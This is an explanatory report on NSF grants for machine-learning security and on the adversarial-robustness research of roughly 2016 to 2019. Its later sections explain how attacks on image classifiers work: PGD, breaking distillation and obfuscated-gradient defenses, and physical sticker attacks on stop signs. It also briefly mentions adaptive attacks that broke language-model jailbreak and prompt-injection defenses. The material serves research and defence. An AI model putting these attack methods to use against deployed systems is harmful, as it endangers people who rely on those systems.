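The largest CPS project with a clear link to learning is VeHICaL, led from Berkeley by Sanjit Seshia. NSF's *Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems* lists award number 1545126, a start date of September 2016, and $3,590,000 for Berkeley. The whole project received $4.6 million over five years, according to TerraSwarm Research Center's *TerraSwarm PIs Sanjit Seshia and Richard Murray Receive NSF "Frontier" Award* (2016). The remaining $1 million or so went to partners under awards 1544714 and 1544924. Caltech and the University of North Carolina both took part. *VeHICaL*, by Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, gives an end date of August 2023, two years later than planned.

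VeHICaL is about cars and drones that share control with a person. Such a machine can be unsafe even if its automatic controller is proven safe, because the controller can hand over to a driver who is looking at his phone. The researchers therefore wanted to design the controller and the human interface together and prove properties of both, including the rules for handing over control. They divided the work into four parts: mathematical models; techniques for learning, verification and control; the design of sensors and interfaces; and tests on vehicles. Learning is one item in the second part, so it would be wrong to count all $4.6 million as money for making learned systems safe.

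Three smaller awards are more directly about learned components. All are early-career (CAREER) awards, and all appear on the website of the CPS research community. (Their titles don't begin with the name of a program, as those of most SaTC and FMitF awards do, so the link to CPS is a little less certain.)

Yasser Shoukry won the first award, NSF's *Decision Procedures for High-Assurance, AI-Controlled, Cyber-Physical Systems*, at the University of Maryland in 2019. He wanted tools that analyze an AI controller and the machine it controls together. Amla described the method as a form of bounded model checking. A computer checks whether any behavior of the system breaks the safety rule within a fixed number of steps. To make this feasible, Shoukry reduces the search to a mixture of logical choices and convex optimization problems, which computers solve efficiently.

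Pierluigi Nuzzo's NSF award at the University of Southern California, *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts*, ran from July 2019 to June 2024. In engineering, a component's contract states what it guarantees as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions. If every component satisfies its contract, engineers can prove properties of the whole system without analyzing it all at once. A learned component cannot be guaranteed to be right every time, so Nuzzo's contracts include probabilities. For example, a contract might state that a camera system detects a pedestrian in daylight with a given probability, and engineers would then calculate what this implies for the car.

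A safety guarantee that assumes daylight does not apply at night. Ivan Ruchkin at the University of Florida works on this problem under CAREER award 2440920, which began in June 2025 and is worth $600,000 over five years, according to the University of Florida's *Ruchkin Receives NSF CAREER Award* (2025). In NSF's *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, he points out that engineers used to write down their assumptions from experience but struggle to do so for a black-box model trained on images or other complex data. He plans to discover the assumptions on which a safety guarantee depends, check them before and during operation, and help the machine recover when one fails. He will test the methods on small racing cars, underwater vehicles and models of street traffic.

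Ruchkin's project addresses a problem that can arise without an attacker, much like that of the hospital neural network given images from an unfamiliar X-ray machine. The Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) program can fund it because the systems it studies move.

### Formal Methods in the Field

The FMitF award most clearly about machine learning is number 1918211, led by Loris D'Antoni at the University of Wisconsin. NSF paid $750,000, the most the call allowed, for work from October 2019 to September 2022. The project aimed to explain the decisions of opaque models by program synthesis. For example, if a network rejected a loan application, the software would write a short, readable program that accounts for the decision and suggests what the applicant could change. For models that process sequences, the explanations would be regular expressions, automata or formulas about the order of events.

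This is relevant to safety in the broad sense, but less directly than a proof. A short program might agree with a network on nearly every input and differ on exactly the ones where the network fails, so someone who reads the program would trust the network too much.

Amla named ten FMitF awards in 2019, about half the number of research awards that NSF had planned for the first two rounds. Only two were under the heading of AI and machine learning. The other one, number 1837129, was about probabilistic programs, which describe a model as code with random choices in it. A third award dealt with predicting danger among connected cars on highways. The remaining seven covered operating systems, computer networks, internet standards and similar software. None was for proving properties of neural networks. (Award 1900676, on networks built for verification, belongs to Software and Hardware Foundations.)

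Amla chose these examples for a talk, so FMitF may well have funded neural network proofs that she left out. Still, two out of ten awards is a modest share for one of the four fields named in the first call. Being named made proposals in that field eligible, but didn't guarantee that NSF would receive good ones.

### The grant behind the early Berkeley papers

Research on the security of machine learning is older than SaTC. Starting in 2006, a group at Berkeley published some of the first papers, including a 2008 paper on an attack that made a spam filter useless by tampering with 1% of its training messages. In the 2008 paper, the group acknowledged NSF award 0424422, along with money from the Air Force, the Department of Homeland Security, the state of California and many companies.

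Award 0424422 funded TRUST, the Team for Research in Ubiquitous Secure Technology. TRUST was an NSF Science and Technology Center, funded through a separate program for large centers in any field of science rather than through Cyber Trust, SaTC's predecessor. *UC Berkeley to lead $19 million NSF center on cybersecurity research* (2005) reported that NSF would pay nearly $19 million over five years, with a possible $20 million extension. NSF granted the extension and lists the final total as $37,315,095 for 2005 to 2015. By comparison, the entire 2004 Cyber Trust competition had $30 million for 20 to 40 awards.

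The long TRUST abstract covers software security, cryptographic protocols, network security, sensors, economics, privacy and public policy, but does not mention attacks on machine learning. The Berkeley group seems to have found the subject while working under a broad computer security grant that left room for it. TRUST was outside the core programs, so the spam filter paper can't be credited to them.

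### Did the researchers or the wording come first?

Putting the awards and the changes in NSF's calls in order of date gives different answers for different programs.

| Date | Awards that began | Change in NSF's wording |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Virginia (evasion of classifiers); VeHICaL | |
| August 2017 | Georgia Tech (malware detection); Wang (detecting adversarial examples) | |
| Early 2018 | | First FMitF call names machine learning |
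| August to October 2018 | Columbia and NYU; MIT; Carnegie Mellon; Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning | |
| 2019 | | SaTC call NSF 19-603 adds attacks on models |
| October 2019 | Wisconsin (explanations) | |
| Fiscal year 2024 | | SaTC call NSF 24-504 adds generative AI |
| October 2025 | Penn State and Duke (prompt injection) | |

In SaTC, researchers clearly took up this topic before NSF changed the text of its call. Seven projects on attacks against models, or defenses, began before NSF 19-603 came out, and their proposals are older still because NSF needs months to review them. The five projects with known amounts total about $13 million, most of it for the center. NSF's record of the center's later Wisconsin award lists NSF 17-576 as the call, which confirms that the center was funded under the old text.

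There are two reasons not to make too much of this. First, the center's work on corrupted training data could fit under the old topic on intrusion detection. Second, NSF's staff were not necessarily slow to see the problem just because researchers came first. Program officers had to recommend all seven projects, and by October 2018 NSF was presenting one of them as the highlight of the year. More likely, the people running SaTC were interested by 2017 or 2018 and updated the call when they next revised it. It is unknown whether these awards led to the revision.

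The order is reversed for language models. One part of the prompt injection project has an award number beginning with 24, which roughly indicates the year NSF received the proposal. The team therefore probably applied under NSF 24-504, the first SaTC call to mention the security of generative systems.

FMitF also included machine learning in its call before it made any awards, since a new program has to issue a call first. But researchers did not need that call to start work. The Software and Hardware Foundations award for improving Reluplex, the neural network verifier, has a number beginning with 18, which means its team applied to a general program at about the time FMitF opened.

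The comparison is least informative for CPS. VeHICaL had "learning" in its title more than four years before the 2021 call listed machine learning as a core research area, but NSF may have mentioned learning in a call between those dates.

### What abstracts leave out

Some abstracts describe planned work as if it were already done. In the abstract for the 2017 award, Wang writes in the present tense that his system "effectively discriminates adversarial inputs," though the grant was supposed to pay for developing it. Readers could mistake such sentences for findings and conclude that defenses against adversarial examples have worked since 2017.

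Sometimes the work began before the award. Columbia and NYU had already put preliminary code for DeepXplore and BadNets online when their project started, so the grant paid to develop existing tools further.

Research also goes in directions that grant abstracts don't describe, so searching abstracts for keywords misses some relevant work. The public record of NSF's *VeHICaL* (2018) lists a paper on learning reward functions from people's preferences, in which a machine works out what a person wants by asking which of two behaviors is better. This is relevant to systems that pursue unintended goals, but a reader of the abstract would learn only that the project involved "learning." TRUST is a more extreme case, since its abstract gives no hint of the work for which machine learning researchers remember it.

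Counting awards can also overstate the number of projects, because NSF gives each university in a collaborative project its own award with the same abstract. The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning can appear six times in a search, or seven with the later Wisconsin award. A project on defenses against evasion attacks appears both in its original record and under award 1937786, which NSF dates from July 2019. NSF also lists Nuzzo's abstract a second time, with up to $214,000 in funding that runs to October 2026. This money may be the unspent part of the original grant.

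Grouping the records by abstract gives the correct number of projects but not always the correct amount of money. If partners started a project together, the correct total is the sum of their awards. If a grant moved to another university, that sum can count the same dollars twice. The abstracts look identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two apart.

Finally, someone has to classify each project by topic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, a study of NSF's AI grants from 2018 to 2022, sorted a random sample of award abstracts by hand and warned that its results depend heavily on individual judgment. For example, the Carnegie Mellon project's abstract could support classifying it as either security of machine learning or machine learning for security.

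## Attack and defense experiments under cybersecurity grants

In experiments published during the period of these grants, roughly 2016 to 2019, most defenses against attacks on models failed once someone attacked them competently, and the ones that survived made the model less accurate on ordinary images. Researchers changed how they test defenses as a result, and in its current SaTC call NSF asks for results that hold up against strong, adaptive attackers. However, most of the best-known papers don't list SaTC as a funder, and two list no NSF award at all.

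### How to measure robustness

Researchers choose a threat model, search for the worst input it allows, and report how often the network still answers correctly. If a network labels 87% of ordinary test images correctly but only 46% of attacked ones, its "robust accuracy" is 46% for that threat model and search.

For images, the threat model has to limit how much the attacker can change, since otherwise he could replace the picture of a stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used the three common measures of change:

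- L0 is the number of pixels that differ, however large the differences are.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between two images, each treated as a long list of numbers. It can stay small even if every pixel changes a little.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value. A limit of ε on every pixel value is a limit on L∞.

Tape on a stop sign is a small change in L0 but a large one in L∞.

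The threat model also covers what the attacker knows. Most of these experiments are "white-box," meaning the attacker has a full copy of the network. White-box attacks are also relevant when an attacker can only send queries to a model. As Carlini and Wagner point out, the attacker can use the answers to train a substitute, attack the substitute, and try the results on the original. This often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer from one network to another.

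Attackers usually search for the worst input by following the gradient of the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would make the answer worse. Developers use the same calculation to train networks, but they adjust the network's weights instead of the pixels.

Finding an adversarial example proves that the network fails on that input, but failing to find one may only mean that the attacker searched badly. Robust accuracy measured with such attacks is therefore an upper limit on the network's true robustness. Researchers can raise the figure by improving the network or, usually by accident, by testing it with an ineffective attack.

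The experiments below mostly use three public image datasets. MNIST has handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has small color pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Defensive distillation

In 2016, defensive distillation looked like one of the best defenses available. It had cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5% in early tests. Carlini and Wagner then attacked it with a success rate of 100%.

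The method changes the last step of a classifier, which turns a list of raw scores *z* into probabilities:

probability of class *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T*, the temperature, is normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. The developer trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses it to relabel the training images with probabilities. For example, a digit that was labeled "7" might now be 80% a seven and 20% a one. The developer then trains a second network of the same size on the new labels at the same temperature, and runs it at temperature 1. The probability labels were meant to keep the second network from fitting its training data too closely, and so remove the blind spots that attackers exploit.

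A network trained at temperature 100 learns to produce raw scores about 100 times larger than usual to compensate for being divided by the temperature. Carlini and Wagner measured an average size of 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. At temperature 1, such large scores push the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Most earlier attacks failed because they had no gradient to follow, even though the adversarial examples still existed.

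Carlini and Wagner aimed their attack at the raw scores instead of the probabilities, which restored the gradient. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10, under all three measures of change. Raising the temperature had almost no effect on how large the changes had to be (correlation −0.05). They also beat the defense by transferring adversarial examples made for an undefended network.

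### Adversarial training

The defense that has lasted best is also the most direct one: attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. Other researchers had tried this with weak attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down exactly what such training should achieve and used a much stronger attack. Their goal is to find

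min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the network's weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label and *L* for the loss. *S* is the set of changes that the threat model allows, such as every *δ* that moves no pixel value by more than ε. In the inner "max", the attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the answer as wrong as possible. In the outer "min", the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even on those worst images.

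No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). It works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in whichever direction increases the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has moved outside the allowed range. This is the "projection."
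5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used pixel values from 0 to 255, a step size of 2 and an ε of 8, which meant the attacker could change each value by at most 8. A value of 100, for example, could become anything from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 105. If the loss increases with brightness, the first step moves it to 107. The second would move it to 109, so the attacker sets it back to 108. The attacker updates the image's other 3,071 values in the same way at the same time.

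(The name is slightly confusing, because the attacker is climbing toward a higher loss. It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

During training, the developer runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights using the attacked images and their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps for CIFAR-10. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so robust training requires roughly eight times the computation of normal training.

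The loss has many separate peaks within the allowed range, so PGD might get stuck on a low one. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar heights, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. Their experiments supported this well but didn't prove it, and a much higher peak could still exist where PGD never finds it.

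They then tested the trained networks with several attacks. The one-step attack in the table moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the gradient.

| Test | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One-step attack | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD attack transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

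The MNIST result was a large improvement, since the one-step attack alone had reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, the network misclassified more than half of the attacked images, and Mądry and colleagues called this "still far from satisfactory." Robust training also somewhat lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 images without an attack, on which the same kind of network reached 95.2% when trained normally.

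Some small networks trained against PGD learned nothing and gave every image the same label. A network needs more capacity to separate the neighborhoods around images than to separate the images alone.

### Why so many defenses failed

By early 2018 researchers knew to test defenses against strong attacks such as PGD, and many new defenses seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were meant to withstand white-box attackers, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, under the threat model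 each defense's inventors had chosen.

The defenses spoiled the gradient in different ways, so Athalye and colleagues needed different attacks.

Thermometer encoding is a defense that leaves attackers without a usable gradient. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the defended network normally to get its answer, but calculated the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the encoding. Their attack reduced accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images to 0%, from 50% in the inventors' own tests. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. That is worse than adversarial training without the encoding, because the developers had trained the network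 against a weak attack.

Another defense relied on randomness, resizing and padding each ImageNet picture at random before classifying it. An attacker who calculates the gradient for one random choice learns little about the next. The defense's inventors had considered an attack covering many more random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried it out by averaging the gradient over the possible choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

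PixelDefend used a generative model to clean up each image before passing it to the network. The cleanup takes so many steps of calculation that the gradient vanishes before it reaches the pixels. The researchers again used an approximate gradient, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 46% to 9%.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defenses that did not obfuscate gradients. Its accuracy under attack was 47%, close to what they had reported. This is good evidence for the method because Athalye and his coauthors were trying to break it and had broken most of the competing defenses.

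They also listed warning signs that a defense is only hiding its gradient, such as a one-step attack working better than one with many steps, or an attacker without access to the network doing better than one who has a copy. Another check is to remove the limit on changes to the image. The attacker can then turn it into anything, so an attack that still sometimes fails must be defective.

Their main recommendation was to use an *adaptive attack*, one designed after the defense is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. If the developers then change the defense, they need a new adaptive attack. Developers had often tested the broken defenses against strong standard attacks, but those attacks were designed before the defenses existed, whereas a real attacker would study the defense first.

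Athalye and colleagues also recommend counting an image as safe only if every attack on it fails. Suppose that two attacks each fool a network on a different half of the test images. The network's average accuracy across the two attacks is 50%, but an attacker who can try both will succeed every time.

### More images without more labels

After these failures, adversarial training was the main defense that researchers still trusted, and they tried to improve it. One obstacle was the amount of data needed. In a simplified setting where each of two classes is a cloud of points in *d* dimensions, other theorists had shown that learning to resist attacks can take far more examples than learning to classify ordinary points. If *n* examples are enough for ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy takes about ε²√(*d*/*n*) times as many. Ignoring constants, that is 16 times for *n* = 100, *d* = 1,000,000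 and ε = 0.4.

Labels are expensive because people have to write them. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the additional examples don't need labels in this setting. Intuitively, robustness mostly means giving the same answer for an image and slightly altered copies of it, and a developer can train for that without knowing the correct answer.

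They then tested the idea on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 labeled training images. They took 500,000 similar images from a much larger collection, trained an ordinary network on the labeled images, and used it to guess labels for the new ones. Then they applied a form of adversarial training to all 550,000. The resulting network was 62.5% accurate under the strongest of the attacks they tried, which included one tuned against that network. TRADES, the best earlier method that used only the 50,000 labeled images, was 55.4% accurate, and another earlier method that began with adversarial training on ImageNet was 57.4% accurate. Without an attack, the new network was 89.7% accurate, compared with 84.9% for TRADES.

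When Carmon and colleagues used the same extra images in ordinary training, the network scored 96.4% without an attack and 0% with one, so the images helped against attacks only when combined with adversarial training. In a second test, they took labeled photographs of house numbers and deleted the labels on about 531,000 of them. Adding these unlabeled images raised accuracy under attack from 75.3% to 86.0%. Adding them with their true labels raised it to 86.4%, so nearly all of the benefit came from the images themselves.

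The gains shrink as the data grows. The first 100,000 extra CIFAR-10 images provided about half of the improvement. Even so, later teams used larger networks and added millions of training images from generative models. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this kind of test, ranks the results, and variants of adversarial training have long dominated it.

### What randomized smoothing guarantees

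Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because a future attack could be stronger than PGD. Exact proofs about neural networks avoid this problem, but in 2019 they worked only for networks of moderate size. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for networks of any size by changing the classifier and accepting a small chance of error.

The smoothed classifier *g* labels an image *x* by taking a vote over many noisy copies of it. Each copy has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to every pixel. A base classifier *f*, which can be any classifier, labels each copy, and *g* returns the most common label. A small adversarial change to *x* barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can shift the vote only a little. If the leading label is far enough ahead, no small change can alter the result.

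Other researchers had invented the method and proved weaker guarantees for it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible one. Suppose that *f* gives the leading label with probability at least *p*, and any other label with probability at most *q*. Then *g* gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance of

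*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, with σ = 0.5, *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, *R* is 0.64. If *p* rises to 0.99 and *q* falls to 0.01, *R* is 1.16.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst classifier consistent with the votes. With two labels, that classifier splits the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. They calculated how far an image can move before this classifier changes its majority vote. Because such a classifier could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from the votes alone.

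No one can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so users have to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues ran 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the leading label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for *p*, accepting a 0.1% chance that the resulting guarantee was wrong. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, much longer than getting a label without a guarantee.

On ImageNet, their smoothed classifier labeled 49% of test images correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5. Its accuracy without an attack was 67%. More noise gives larger guarantees but makes the images harder to recognize. At a radius of 3.0, only 12% of images were labeled correctly with a guarantee, and accuracy without an attack fell to 44%.

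These distances are small. An L2 distance of 1.0 can change one pixel value by the full 255, or 1,000 values by 8 each. Covering every change of up to 8 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, as in the PGD tests, would take a radius of about 1.74.

The guarantee is only that the label stays the same, which doesn't help if the label was wrong to begin with. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. An attacker who can't change the label may still be able to make the vote so close that the system declines to answer.

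Carmon and colleagues found that their extra images also helped when they used smoothing. They could guarantee the correct label for 63.8% of CIFAR-10 test images against any change of up to 2 in each pixel value, compared with 58.6% without the extra images.

### Are small pixel changes the right test?

One criticism is that researchers spent years on small pixel changes because this threat model is easy to write as a formula, and that progress on it is weak evidence about real danger. Few criminals would bother to change every pixel in an image by 3%. Someone who wants a car to run a stop sign can cover or steal the sign, and someone who wants to get past an image filter can send a different picture.

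The researchers accept part of this criticism. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no measure of distance matches human perception perfectly. Mądry and colleagues hoped that later researchers would find better measures of similarity.

Robustness to one kind of change also doesn't reliably carry over to others. NSF's records list an experiment on this under award 2343611, the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning's later award at Wisconsin. The team trained MNIST networks against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks at once (L1 measures the total size of all the changes). The networks labeled only about 50% of attacked images correctly, and they did worse on each kind of attack than networks trained against that kind alone. The researchers attributed part of the problem to masked gradients, which had made the training attacks too weak.

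Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) showed in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that attacks also work on real objects. They put black and white stickers on a stop sign so that a network would read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Because the stickers had to work from many distances and angles, the team optimized one pattern over many photographs and simulated views of the sign. They confined the pattern to areas shaped like graffiti, which most people ignore, and penalized colors that a printer can't reproduce.

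In the lab, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, and the network classified all 15 images as the speed limit sign. They also filmed the sign with a phone while driving toward it at up to 20 mph, and checked every tenth frame. The attack worked in 84.8% of the frames they checked. In the same test with a clean stop sign, the network classified every frame correctly. Against another network, trained mainly on German signs, a similar pattern succeeded in 80% of the lab images and 87.5% of the video frames.

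These results don't show that stickers would crash a real car. Eykholt and colleagues built both networks themselves, had full access to them, and cropped each image by hand so the sign filled the frame. With partly random cropping, the success rate against the first network fell to 70%, although the network misread the sign in some way 90% of the time. A real car also has to find the sign in the scene first, a step their experiment left out.

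The experiment shows a real danger, but it also partly supports the critics, because the stickers make large, visible changes to a small area rather than invisible changes to every pixel. The standard defenses were built for invisible changes. Researchers later tested two of them, adversarial training and randomized smoothing, against well-known physical attacks and found that neither helped much.

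Resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for an image classifier. If a network changes its answer about a stop sign when every pixel shifts by an amount people can't see, it has probably not learned what a stop sign is, and there is little reason to trust it under larger changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) explained this weakness by showing that image collections contain patterns that predict the label well but are brittle and mean nothing to people. A network that learns to use these patterns becomes more accurate on ordinary tests but easier to attack. It can also make mistakes without an attacker, since a pattern that predicts the label in one hospital's X-rays may be missing from another's.

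*The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* describes several problems that have the same basic mathematical structure as attack and defense, but in which nobody is trying to break anything. In strategic classification, for example, loan applicants may change their applications because they know how the bank's model scores them.

The best argument that the work was worthwhile is its relevance to language models, mainly because of what researchers learned about testing defenses. Text has no good equivalent of ε, since someone trying to make a chatbot ignore its rules can type anything. PGD can't be applied directly either, because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by tiny amounts. NSF listed adapting the existing methods to such discrete inputs as one of the tasks in its description of the MIT project on robust machine learning.

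The lessons about evaluation carried over to language models almost unchanged. Researchers who test defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection now expect a stated threat model and an attacker who knows the defense. They have also run into the same failures that Athalye and colleagues reported in 2018. In 2025, evaluators used adaptive attacks to break most of a set of published language model defenses, including several that had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests.

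Researchers should test a safeguard against an attacker who understands it. This rule also applies to tests of whether a model will evade oversight, although failure is harder to define there than in stop-sign recognition.

### Who paid for the experiments

The acknowledgements give the following funders:

| Paper | NSF awards | Other funders |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | None | Intel, Qualcomm, Cisco, the Air Force, the Hewlett Foundation |
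| Mądry and colleagues | 1553428, 1111109 | Google, the Sloan Foundation |
| Eykholt and colleagues | 1422211, 1616575, 1646392, 1740897, 1565252 | Berkeley DeepDrive, the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations, and others |
| Athalye and colleagues | CNS-1514457 | Qualcomm, the Hewlett Foundation |
| Cohen and colleagues | None | Bosch Center for AI |
| Carmon and colleagues | 1553086 (CAREER) | Open Philanthropy, Google, the Sloan Foundation, the Navy |

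None of these acknowledgements mentions SaTC, but that doesn't rule the program out, because researchers often give only an award's number. The award number given by Athalye and colleagues starts with CNS, for NSF's Division of Computer and Network Systems. That division handles many SaTC awards, so they may well have had a security grant. But it also handles CPS and networking awards, so the prefix isn't enough to credit the paper to SaTC.

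The award number suggests that the main grant for adversarial training did not come from SaTC. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) gives the full number of the main award to Mądry's group as CCF-1553428. CCF is the Division of Computing and Communication Foundations, which mostly funds theory, algorithms and software research.

*Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), a less famous paper, lists SaTC award 1406192 and two other NSF awards in its acknowledgements. It attacks defenses that obfuscate gradients, the kind Athalye and colleagues broke, but assumes the attacker knows only part of the system. The award number suggests that NSF received the SaTC proposal around 2014, when few people were studying attacks on neural networks. The team may therefore have taken up the subject while working on a broader security grant, as the Berkeley spam filter group had done a decade earlier.

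The experiment on several kinds of attack at once also counts toward SaTC, since NSF lists it under the center's award. The paper came out in 2019, but that award officially began in October 2022. NSF probably moved part of the center's existing grant to a new number, and the publications moved with it.

The Virginia project on evading classifiers now also has a firmer link to SaTC. The University of Virginia's *Automatic Techniques for Evaluating and Hardening Machine Learning Classifiers* gives the project's number as CNS-1619098 and its full title, which begins with "TWC," for trustworthy computing. That was the name of SaTC's predecessor and later a label for one group of SaTC projects.

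A list of famous papers is a poor sample of what a program funded, because most SaTC awards are small and most papers from small awards never become famous, whoever pays for them. But the list is evidence against the idea that SaTC created this field. Carlini and Wagner set the standard for attacks with money from technology companies, the Air Force and a foundation, and a German manufacturer's research center supported the first author of the best guarantee for randomized smoothing.

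SaTC's support for adversarial training at MIT also came after the main result. Mądry and colleagues released their paper in June 2017, and MIT's SaTC project on robust machine learning began in August 2018. In the project's abstract, NSF described adversarial training as "the current dominant approach," and the grant was for studying its limits.

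## Proofs about neural networks

Verification researchers try to prove that no input in a given set can make a network fail, which attacks can't show. In 2017 the best tool often needed hours or days to prove one property of a network with 300 units. In the field's 2026 competition, the winner settled 94% of the problems, including every one about a network with 138 million parameters. The documented link between NSF's security and formal methods programs and this progress is weak. The proofs cover only properties that somebody can write as a formula, and few such properties exist for large models.

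### The problem and why it is hard

A verification problem consists of a network *f*, a set *X* of allowed inputs and a property *P* of the output. The task is to show that

*f*(*x*) satisfies *P* for every *x* in *X*.

For robustness to small pixel changes, *X* is the set of all images within ε of a given image, and *P* is that the network gives them all the same label as the given image. For a network that advises pilots, *X* could be every situation in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and *P* could be that the network never outputs "clear of conflict."

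A verifier can find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in *X* whose output breaks *P*), or stop without an answer. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer given unlimited time.

Most of the arithmetic in a network is easy to analyze, because each unit begins by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The trouble comes from the next step, the activation function. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

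ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

A ReLU unit is either on, passing a positive number through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. Fixing which units are on would reduce the network to one linear formula, and standard software could quickly find its maximum. But *n* units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

A clever method can skip most of these cases in practice, but probably not for every network. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete by building logic out of ReLUs. If *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when none is. Enough of these pieces can turn any 3-SAT puzzle, a notoriously hard type, into a question about a network. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and most computer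 scientists believe that no method can do that.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and a network with two ReLU units:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

Is *y* always at most 2.5?

The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which keeps only the lowest and highest possible values at each step. The first sum lies between 0 and 2, and the difference lies between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, the ranges are 0 to 2 and 0 to 1, so *y* is at most 3. This bound is correct but too weak to answer the question, because interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they had separate inputs. The units cannot both reach their maximum at once, since the first reaches 2 only when *x*₂ is 1 and the second reaches 1 only when *x*₂ is 0.

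Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. The first sum is never negative, so only the second unit can switch:

- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second unit is on, and *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) + (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₁, which is at most 2.
- If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the second unit is off, and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is less than 2.

So *y* never exceeds 2 and the property holds. This example needed only one split, but a network with hundreds of undecided units could need an astronomical number. Much of the progress since 2017 has come from reducing the number of splits.

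### Searching for a counterexample

Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property, and if it covers every possibility without finding one, the property is proved. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. The simplex method moves from one candidate solution to another, repairing whatever constraint the current one violates. The new idea in Reluplex is to let candidates temporarily violate the ReLU constraints too. Each ReLU's input and output are separate variables, and their values may be inconsistent until the algorithm corrects them.

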